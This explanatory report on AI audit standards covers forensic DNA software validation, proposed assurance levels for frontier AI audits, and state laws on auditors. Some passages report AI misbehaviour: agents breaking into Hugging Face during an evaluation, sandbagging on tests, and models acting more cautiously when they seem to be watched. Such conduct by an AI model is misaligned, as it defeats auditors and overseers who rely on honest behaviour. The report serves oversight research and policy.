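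Another fault is that the standard covers error rates and the analyst's inputs in separate clauses, although the two are related. A laboratory can measure error rates using the true number of contributors, then change that number in a separate experiment and note whether the likelihood ratios rise or fall. It would comply without finding out how often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results.

New York's 2021 report suggests that such mistakes are common. Analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in samples of this kind. For some other false negatives, the laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and rerun the software. That may be true, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts would notice.

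A requirement to "address" or "consider" something can be met with very little work. Palm Beach "addressed" the precision of a new version of STRmix by citing its earlier validation of an older version and its tests of sensitivity and specificity. Under the researchers' lenient reading, a test of two samples could be "sufficient". Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures in its main tests of errors, whereas New York used 40 in 2021. If each sample counts as one result, a laboratory that saw no errors in 17 samples could be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate was below about one in six. With 40 samples, the figure would be about one in 14.

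The standard also leaves unclear who should do the validation. Colorado's quality director wrote that ESR, a developer of STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's validation. If ESR's staff also made the choices that analysts normally make, the tests would show little about how Colorado's own analysts perform.

Three of the five reports are older than the standard, so the researchers suggest that it fits what laboratories were already doing. The standard did require some change in Texas. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the state's Department of Public Safety adopted most of the standard in October 2023 but didn't adopt the clauses on documenting validations and compliance until May 2025.

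### The board's case for flexibility

The AAFS Standards Board had heard this criticism long before the study. In the first round of comments on the draft, which ended before November 2018, a commenter warned that laboratories could run studies that met the standard but were "wholly inadequate". The board called the comment "non-actionable" because it gave no specifics.

One of the more specific comments asked for a minimum number of samples, or a rule for deciding when a laboratory has enough. The board replied that the right number depends on the laboratory's methods and plans. One laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures and decide not to interpret them, while another that intends to interpret them needs many more. That is a good reason not to set one number for every laboratory, but it does not explain why a laboratory should not have to justify its own number.

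The AAFS Standards Board did tighten some of the wording. In the second round, it agreed that laboratories "shall", not "should", consider the effect of a wrong number of contributors. But this change makes little difference as long as laboratories only have to consider the effect.

Two changes that the board recorded as accepted are missing from the published standard. One commenter wanted a fully independent body to repeat the developer's validation. Another wanted to restore a sentence from an earlier draft that based the acceptable amount of variation on precision tests. The published text only recommends that these tests show what range of values to expect. The records give no reason for either omission. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends involving defence lawyers and other outsiders in writing standards, and these omissions suggest that inviting their comments is not enough.

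Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, has published a detailed claim of compliance, *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023). For five of the requirements, its answer begins "These studies have been conducted" and refers to a table of more than 40 studies. The table lists the topics each study covers but not the results, so a reader who wants error rates has to look up or request the studies. Cybergenetics also applies its claim to every laboratory that uses TrueAllele and says that all of them do their own internal validations, but an auditor would still need to check at each laboratory whether the test samples resemble its cases.

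Cybergenetics has continued to cite its record in court. Its *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026) appeared two months after the study but does not rebut it, since the study examined only STRmix reports. If judges admit results partly because a laboratory complied with a standard, a record of admissions is also weak evidence that the standard works.

### Specialised tests, missing audit rules

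The study does not show how common these faults are. The researchers estimate from the number of laboratories using STRmix that there are about 100 validation reports, and the repository had five. Those five share much of their structure and language, probably because laboratories used the same guidelines and a template from STRmix's developers. Public data is scarce beyond STRmix too. NIST concluded in a 2021 draft review that there was too little of it to independently assess the reliability of methods for interpreting DNA mixtures.

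Accreditation assessors might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. A laboratory may set limits on use in its casework rules, which fall under two companion standards that the study did not examine. Two of the five researchers, Krane and Adams, frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them relevant experience but also a professional interest in the dispute. Still, if an assessor would accept the lenient reading, one report without limits on use is enough to show that the standard permits such a report.

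A standard for one technology in one setting can therefore still fail. Specialisation helped in some ways, because a general audit standard would not have told laboratories to test the software on decayed DNA or with wrong estimates of the number of contributors. But most of the missing rules have little to do with DNA. An auditor of hiring software should also state the intended use, set limits before seeing the results, test the software together with the people who operate it and disclose who did the work. A common method could have supplied these rules without imposing the same sample size or error limit on every laboratory.

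The board could add them when it revises the standard. OSAC (2025) reported that work on the revision had begun, with a notice published in September 2025, before the study came out. The new edition will also cover how laboratories develop and verify their rules for casework, which could bring analysts' decisions into the tests. The revision was not among the drafts that OSAC listed as open for comment in November 2026.

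## Audits of frontier AI companies

Specialists can write tests for forensic DNA software because it has a single purpose. A frontier AI model has many uses, and its developer cannot list them all in advance. The same model might write a wedding speech, repair a bank's software and, without safeguards, help someone make a nerve agent. An auditor therefore cannot start with a deployment context and work out how serious each kind of error would be there.

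AI can also cause harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits the attack with making the world aware that frontier models need safeguards. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products could have missed those agents.

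Audits of frontier companies therefore examine the whole company and focus on severe harm. The fullest plan for these audits is the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Several of its authors work for organisations that test frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

### What the auditors would examine

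The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is a fairly easy test, because "unintended behaviour" can describe almost any failure. The list deliberately leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

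Auditors would look at the company's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions, because looking at only one can mislead. A company may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may change a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out in small steps when it works as an agent. Good safeguards on a public service are little help if a thief can copy the model and run it without them.

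To find such problems, auditors need access to things companies normally keep secret. They may have to test a version of the model without safeguards, to see the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. The company could protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors may.

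The proposal is weakest on audit criteria. Auditors would compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI still lacks criteria that are universally accepted or detailed enough to audit against. They leave companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to develop them.

### Four levels of assurance

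The proposal does standardise how to describe an audit's depth. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an auditor can claim, not how well the company did, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees of the models | What the auditor sees of the company | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
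|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions, with safety filters on or off | Organisation chart, signed statements, a few internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internal workings, with samples of training and test logs | Safety arguments, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
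| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including training data and detailed records of computing power | Any process or decision, and all relevant staff | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with logs that reveal tampering | The same, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

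The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. The costs are also loose estimates.

Suppose a developer claims that it has tested all its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that none exceeds the limit in its safety policy. At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on one system, reads the documents provided and asks key staff who reports to whom. The auditor might find that the model can write working attack code, but if the developer says it has no other models, the auditor largely takes its word. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

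At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. The auditor also looks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it can still miss problems outside the sample. If the company had 40 versions of its models, three of them dangerous, and the auditor picked eight at random, the auditor would have an even chance of missing all three.

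An AAL-3 auditor could detect a large undeclared training run by comparing the records of computing power with the list of training runs. The auditor would follow major decisions as the company made them, and someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The company might still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is for situations in which people assume the company will cheat if it can. Auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported hidden computing power. This level is modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

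### What the levels leave incomparable

One scale can therefore cover both a three-week check for a cautious customer and the verification of a treaty. A reader who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor took a good deal on trust. That is useful, but it only lets readers compare how deep two audits went.

For example, two companies might each measure how often their best model succeeds in simulated cyberattacks. Company A's policy forbids releasing a model that succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time, and company B's sets the limit at 50 per cent. Both release a model that succeeds 35 per cent of the time. An AAL-2 auditor, checking each company against its own policy, would find A in breach and B compliant, so the company with the stricter policy would look worse even though the models are equally capable. An auditor could criticise B's limit as out of line with best practice, but would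 first need an accepted view of best practice.

Scope can also differ, since one AAL-2 audit might cover only cyberattacks and another only emotional dependence. Each level also combines several requirements, such as access and time, that an audit can meet to different degrees. An auditor who got full access to a model's internal workings for three weeks would have more access than AAL-1 requires but far less time than AAL-3 requires. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and want somebody to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until that is done, a reader cannot assume that AAL-2 means the same thing at two audit firms.

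Some audit conclusions also go out of date faster than others. A company's management may stay much the same for a year, but its chatbot's behaviour can change overnight. The proposal includes yearly or half-yearly reviews of management, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of behaviour. An audit report's conclusions would lapse when the conditions stated in the report changed.

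The scheme doesn't fit every frontier model either, because it is designed for models that stay under the developer's control. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anybody can copy the model and remove its safeguards, so an audit of the developer's controls covers less of the risk.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers using the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 (2025) lets companies design their own risk-management practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies say. It does not require an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says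 the Illinois audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York law.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.

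The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

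Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it deals with these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protection of unreleased models and the risks from models that only staff use. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its framework, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

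SB 315 therefore specifies the subjects but lets the company choose the thresholds. In the earlier example, A could be fined for breaking its own rule, while B would have broken none. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its framework or lies about it, but has no clear grounds to fail a company for having a lenient one. The Digital Services Act similarly lets platforms supply the benchmarks for their own audits.

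The Illinois law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not name any. That phrase has an established meaning in financial auditing. The closest equivalent for frontier AI may be AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier evaluations. It covers topics including who the evaluators are, what limits were placed on their access and what they may publish. The law also does not set an assurance level. The required assessment of internal controls seems to call for more than a few weeks of testing, but a company could argue that AAL-1 is enough.

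The fines are small for companies of this size. A company that skips an audit or breaks the framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as the maximum first fine, so the law relies heavily on companies' fear of bad publicity.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker in law but takes effect sooner. It is voluntary; Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding". The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Stan, each of the six companies will hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is due to set minimum internal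 standards for those controls and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2028, required by law | Not required | Promised, with no date for finishing |
| Standard for the auditor's work | "Generally accepted" standards, none named | Not applicable | Left undefined |
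| What the company is checked against | The law's requirements and the company's own framework | The company's published practices | The company's own controls and internal standards |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company |

None of the three names a specific standard for auditors to follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an outsider will check the companies' controls, but the companies do write the rules for those controls. Because each company will hire its auditor a month before its internal standards are due, it may be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

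Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules if the state finds that the federal incident-reporting rules and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

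### Common standards or better methods first

People who sell assurance tend to think the missing standards can be written now. Desai, whose firm offers accredited AI assurance, argues that accountants and security assessors have spent decades working out rules on competence, independence and quality control. She wants audit teams to combine people who understand models with people who know how to examine internal controls. She cites, as a sign of progress, a joint service from the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. However, it covers only agents, and a frontier company could conceal or get wrong many other things.

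Some researchers doubt that anybody knows how to do the technical part of an audit. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* on a study by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, which gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor may see good behaviour without knowing whether customers would see it too.

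Experts disagree about how to audit frontier models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such random samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen. A standard that prescribed one approach today might have to be rewritten within a year.

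Deeper access can make auditors less independent. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The same objection applies to AAL-3, which keeps the lead auditor at one company for years. Paying auditors from a source other than the company would remove the financial pressure but not the friendships, so rotating the auditors would probably be necessary as well.

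Independence is also difficult because there are very few clients. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a firm's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees, and had no other work, would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each. Such firms will need other work, or the limit will have to be higher.

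*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, takes a position between these views. It supports the approach of SB 53, in which companies with the most expertise choose their practices and public bodies verify them, partly because the resulting evidence can inform later rules. It advises California to strengthen its system for assessing frontier AI and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers OpenAI, but the report does not simply endorse leaving matters to companies.

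*Trust but Verify* identifies several choices for California, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. This may matter more than any rule for auditors. If a company's framework commits it only to "appropriate testing", an auditor can confirm little more than that some testing took place. If the framework lists the tests, the limits and the person who can stop a release, an auditor can check each of them, and outsiders can see that B's limit is more than twice A's. Regulators could require this much detail without choosing the limits themselves.

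The doubts about test methods are also a poor reason to delay rules on conflicts of interest, access and reporting, since these rules do not depend on how models behave. Auditors need more freedom in designing tests. Brundage and colleagues would let them choose their own measures and change the scope during the audit, but require them to document the work well enough for another auditor to repeat it. That freedom would also make it easier for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, so supervisors would have to repeat some audits.

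### Fairness and everyday reliability

A standard for severe risk could also require auditors to check whether models are fair and generally reliable. The case for including these goals is that hundreds of hiring tools, medical assistants and tutoring programs may be built on one biased model, and their makers cannot inspect its training data. Brundage and colleagues argue similarly for auditing developers on safety and security, because an improvement in the underlying model benefits everything built on it. An auditor who already has access to the training data could examine it for bias at a modest extra cost.

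Many small harms can also add up to more harm than one large one. If a model gave dangerous medical advice in one of every million conversations, a billion conversations would put a thousand people at risk. This would not count as catastrophic risk in Illinois, because the harm would not come from a single incident and such advice is not among the listed causes. The proposal is somewhat broader because it includes biased outputs and failures of ability, but only if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm.

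Fairness is difficult to add mainly because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, which is also what makes frontier audits unusual. An impact ratio requires applicants and a decision about them, and the model has neither until an employer uses it to rank people. The result may depend on the employer's instructions as much as on the model. The auditor could test the model on invented applications, but good results would show little about a tool that uses it to select nurses in Chicago. Reliability has the same problem because the tolerable error rate also depends on the use.

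Covering every goal could also spread auditors too thin. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and there are too few such people already. Specialists in biological weapons and computer security would not be much help with a fairness audit. A single verdict on all these goals could also hide a serious security failure among minor lapses, or make a merely unreliable company look dangerous.

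Brundage and colleagues therefore leave specific uses to other audits, which would build on the audit of the developer. This division makes sense provided that the developer's auditor passes on information that only it can see. The developer could be required to publish figures on bias and reliability for a range of typical tasks and languages, and its auditor could verify them without declaring the model fair. If an employer used the model in a hiring tool, the employer's auditor would then test the finished tool on real applicants. Without the verified figures, that auditor might find a disparity but be unable to tell whether the model or the employer's use of it was the cause.

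## Policies that allow for more than one standard

An auditor examining a model's developer and an auditor examining a hiring tool built on that model will probably follow different standards. A government that accepts this can still influence how the standards fit together, who may apply them and what auditors must publish.

### A common core with profiles

One option is a general framework with profiles, like those that Bisconti and Galisai propose for the EU's standards. NIST, the American standards institute, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, *govern* (assign responsibilities), *map* (work out the context and the possible harms), *measure* (test for them) and *manage* (respond). A profile sets out which parts of the framework apply in one setting and how to interpret them there. NIST published a profile for generative AI in 2024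 and has a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, which Transparency Coalition links to.

Suppose a water company uses AI to set the dose of chlorine. Under the general framework, the company would show that the system is reliable and document its limits. A profile could add requirements that would make no sense for a hiring tool, such as testing the system with a broken sensor and making sure an operator can take over within a stated time.

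The framework is easy to adopt because it is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but this also makes it a weak basis for audits. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that it sets expectations for trustworthy AI without specifying how to audit them. A profile could supply the missing tests and limits, but one that only rephrases the general text for a new industry would be of little use to auditors.

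Computer security has tried a stricter version of this idea for more than 25 years. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Governments or groups of experts write a *protection profile*, which lists the security requirements for one type of product. The vendor writes a *security target*, which states what its product is supposed to do. The security target can follow a protection profile but doesn't have to. A laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national body issues the certificate.

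The Common Criteria scheme traditionally grades evaluations on seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Like the levels proposed for frontier AI companies, these describe how thoroughly an evaluator checked the claims. An EAL4 product can be less secure than an EAL2 product if its vendor made weaker security claims.

About 30 countries recognise certificates under a shared arrangement, so a vendor can sell in many of them after one evaluation. The arrangement originally covered certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 it has generally covered them only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile that the member countries developed together. The members made this change to make evaluations more comparable, which was difficult while vendors could write their own targets.

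Microsoft's Windows 2000 shows that a certificate can arrive late and cover much less than most buyers have in mind. The system went on sale in February 2000 and received its EAL4 certificate in October 2002. The certificate was not false, but the profile behind it assumed well-managed computers and users who were not hostile. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

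Evaluations at that level commonly cost vendors hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each certificate covers only the version that the laboratory examined. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because a developer may change a model several times while the laboratory is still testing it. The United States has since dropped the levels from its scheme. It now evaluates products only against approved profiles with prescribed tests, and expects laboratories to finish within about six months. This is faster, but a product without a suitable profile cannot enter the scheme. Designers of a similar scheme for AI would also have to choose between waiting for profiles and letting vendors define their own targets.

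### A standing board

Someone also has to keep the profiles up to date. Manheim and colleagues think that fixed standards do harm because they multiply and go out of date. Their 2024 preprint calls creating auditing standards "actively harmful" because it adds to a collection of inconsistent rules that people ignore. The published version says only that current approaches can be harmful.

AutoGPT, a program from early 2023, illustrates how an audit standard could become outdated. It used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. People had assumed that a model which only produced text could not act as an agent, so developers' internal audits had not tested for that ability. A standard written a few months earlier would probably have had the same gap.

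Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board that revises auditing methods as the technology changes. They borrow from several industries:

- In finance, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) regularly issues guidance when a new accounting problem comes up.
- In aviation, the American regulator's assessments cover how employees perceive their company's safety culture.
- In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration inspects manufacturers regularly, publishes the results and concentrates on the greatest risks.

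The board could set a baseline for all AI systems, adapt its rules on company governance to each industry, and add requirements for particular uses. A model that designs dental implants would face stricter requirements than one that designs car parts, and a model that makes objects for online games would face the loosest. This is close to a common core with profiles, except that one body would be responsible for all of it.

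The risk that companies would capture the board is a serious objection. The board would need their knowledge, and Manheim and colleagues want industry to take part, although they criticise industry-led schemes as attempts to avoid regulation. They also concede that a board would not solve the problem by itself. The FASB's history supports this concern. In 1994, under pressure from companies and the Senate, it abandoned a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense, and it adopted the rule ten years later. A compulsory fee on listed companies now pays for most of the FASB's work, so no single donor can threaten to withdraw its money, but the fee does not stop lobbying.

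Boards can also be slow. The FASB put leases on its agenda in 2006 and issued the new rule in 2016. An AI board that worked ten times as fast would still need a year, and Manheim and colleagues doubt that a standard written today will be good enough in a year. They propose keeping principles stable and issuing quick guidance on how to apply them, as the American workplace-safety regulator does in letters about new cases. That seems workable for a principle such as "test the system in the form in which people use it". It helps less with a numerical limit, which somebody has to change formally.

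Frequent revision makes audit results harder to compare across years. If a company passes under the 2027 rules and fails under the 2028 rules, a reader cannot tell whether the company got worse or the rules got stricter. Auditors could report results under both versions for a year, though this would take some extra work.

### Regulating the auditors

A government can also regulate auditors without specifying what an audit must cover. California enacted two such laws on 9 September 2026. Virginia considered one such law and ordered a study.

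| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State designation of expert auditors, called independent verification organisations | A public register of AI auditors | A study of whether to set up a system for such organisations |
| Who must comply | Auditors that want the designation | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit | The state commission that does the study |
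| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Register open, and compulsory, by 1 January 2029 | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
| What an earlier draft included | A legal advantage for developers of certified models | 12-month gaps between working for a company and auditing it | Licences for verification organisations |

Under the text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), auditors apply to the state's Government Operations Agency. They must show their qualifications and list the benchmarks, measures and methods they propose to use. The agency considers their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors, taking account of misleading reports, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Designated auditors may therefore use different tests, but each must disclose its tests to the state.

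The law does not require anyone to have an audit or hire a designated auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. One earlier draft would have granted developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so legislators were right to drop it.

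According to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a later draft of the bill told a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, the agency instead develops criteria for choosing auditors, considers existing standards, and convenes working groups to help identify suitable standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California thus moved from writing standards to selecting auditors, though it could still favour some standards over others.

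AB 1405 is compulsory but requires less expertise. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors pay a fee, give the state information about themselves and display a registration number in their advertising. They may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, or audit a company if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already have their own regulator.

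The main cost is administration. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year, which would drive out small firms and university groups. The final version may cost less, and the legislature could pay part of the cost from general taxes.

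The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register of auditors without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. Registration could make a weak auditor look official. But as with frontier audits, the state can set rules on conflicts of interest before tests are settled, and a register at least shows the public who the auditors are. A more serious gap is that SB 813 lets a company pay its own auditor, provided that the fee is reasonable and does not depend on the result. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful after researchers changed who chose and paid them, but California has not copied that part of the approach.

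AB 1405's scope is also narrower than some supporters suggest. It bars unregistered people only from conducting covered audits, although Transparency Coalition describes it as a bar on conducting AI audits. SB 813 defines covered audits as audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. If the register uses the same definition, it could exclude audits that companies buy only to reassure their customers. The timing is also awkward, because compulsory audits start in Illinois a year before California's register has to open.

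Virginia's bill began as a licensing scheme, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The industry association Chamber of Progress opposed it, saying it would add complexity without clear evidence of better protection. The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead has a legislative commission evaluate, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a system of verification organisations would cost. The commission must examine licensing only if it recommends such a system.

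### Separate standards that share definitions

Specialists in fairness, security and robustness could each write their own standard, as long as they use the same basic terms. The requirements for robustness audits that Owotogbe and colleagues published in October 2026 offer a starting point. They define a *robustness claim* as a statement that a particular system will keep behaving acceptably under specified conditions, judged by a stated *acceptance criterion*, or pass mark. Auditors then check whether the evidence supports the claim.

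The same terms work for their example of an image classifier and for an invented hiring audit.

| Shared term | Robustness audit | Fairness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier stays accurate when pictures are noisy | The tool wrongly rejects men and women about equally often |
| Conditions | Noise of a stated strength | Applications for nursing jobs in Chicago |
| Measure | Share of pictures classified correctly | Gap between the rates at which it rejects well-qualified men and women |
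| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% | At most 3 percentage points |
| Evidence | Results on altered pictures | The tool's decisions, with experts' ratings of the applicants |

The two auditors need different skills and data, but a reader can look for the same five items in both reports. Shared terms would also help auditors reuse each other's work. If both describe the system's boundary in the same way, the second auditor can see whether the first examined the software that converts CVs into data.

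Comments from practitioners who rated the robustness requirements prompted a new requirement that the literature review had missed, covering components from outside suppliers. This suggests that specialists should not write such standards from published research alone.

Owotogbe and colleagues define fairness as avoiding "unjustified differences" between groups, but two auditors who accept that definition could still disagree about which differences are justified. Their definition of robustness also includes resistance to deliberate attacks, so a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign would concern both the robustness auditor and the security auditor. Both might run the same test, or each might leave it to the other. Someone has to decide which auditor handles such cases, and even then a company with one product may have to pay for four audits.

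Existing standards are already specialised to some extent. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) mentions separate international technical reports on robustness and on bias, and notes that documents of this kind often set no precise numerical limits. A specialised standard therefore does not necessarily define a pass mark.

### Publishing criteria, measures and thresholds

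The least demanding option is to let auditors use any serious standard but make them publish what they checked, how they measured it and what they counted as acceptable. Take again two vendors whose auditors both found their hiring tools fair. The first auditor required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The second required the tool's rejection rates for well-qualified men and women to differ by no more than 5 percentage points. If both auditors had to publish the underlying counts, a buyer could draw up this table.

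| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 men, 100 women | 100 men, 100 women |
| Well-qualified applicants | 50 men, 40 women | 50 men, 30 women |
| Applicants selected | 50 men, 40 women | 50 men, 30 women |
| Well-qualified applicants selected | 40 men, 24 women | 40 men, 24 women |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Well-qualified applicants rejected | 20% of men, 40% of women | 20% of men, 20% of women |

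Each tool passes its own auditor's test and fails the other's. The buyer still has to decide which test matters more, but can now apply either test to both tools. Publishing only the criteria and thresholds would have shown that the tests differed, but not how each tool would do on the other auditor's test.

Most of this information already exists by the end of an audit, so publishing it takes little extra work. It also carries little risk, except for security details and counts for groups so small that they could identify individuals. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 includes one way to handle secrets. Designated auditors must send the state a yearly report summarising their standards and methods. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to publish the thresholds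 used in each audit.

A disclosure rule should also cover the auditor's contract. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but they want the agreements to be public so that readers know what an auditor may be unable to say.

Disclosure fails when nobody can find the reports or when the reports describe the choices vaguely. New York City's experience suggests that a government should collect the reports in one place and that each report should state the source of its data. Disclosure also does not protect people who have no choice of tool. A rejected applicant may learn from the table that tool A is worse for well-qualified women, but cannot ask the employer to use tool B.

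### Duplicate audits and lenient standards

All of these policies leave companies with several standards to follow. Schiff analysed more than 500 AI standards and describes organisations that are unsure which to adopt. He also cites a 2010 count of over 250 technical standards behind a single laptop. Manufacturers can work with that many, probably because most of those standards cover different parts. AI standards cause more trouble when several cover the same thing in slightly different ways.

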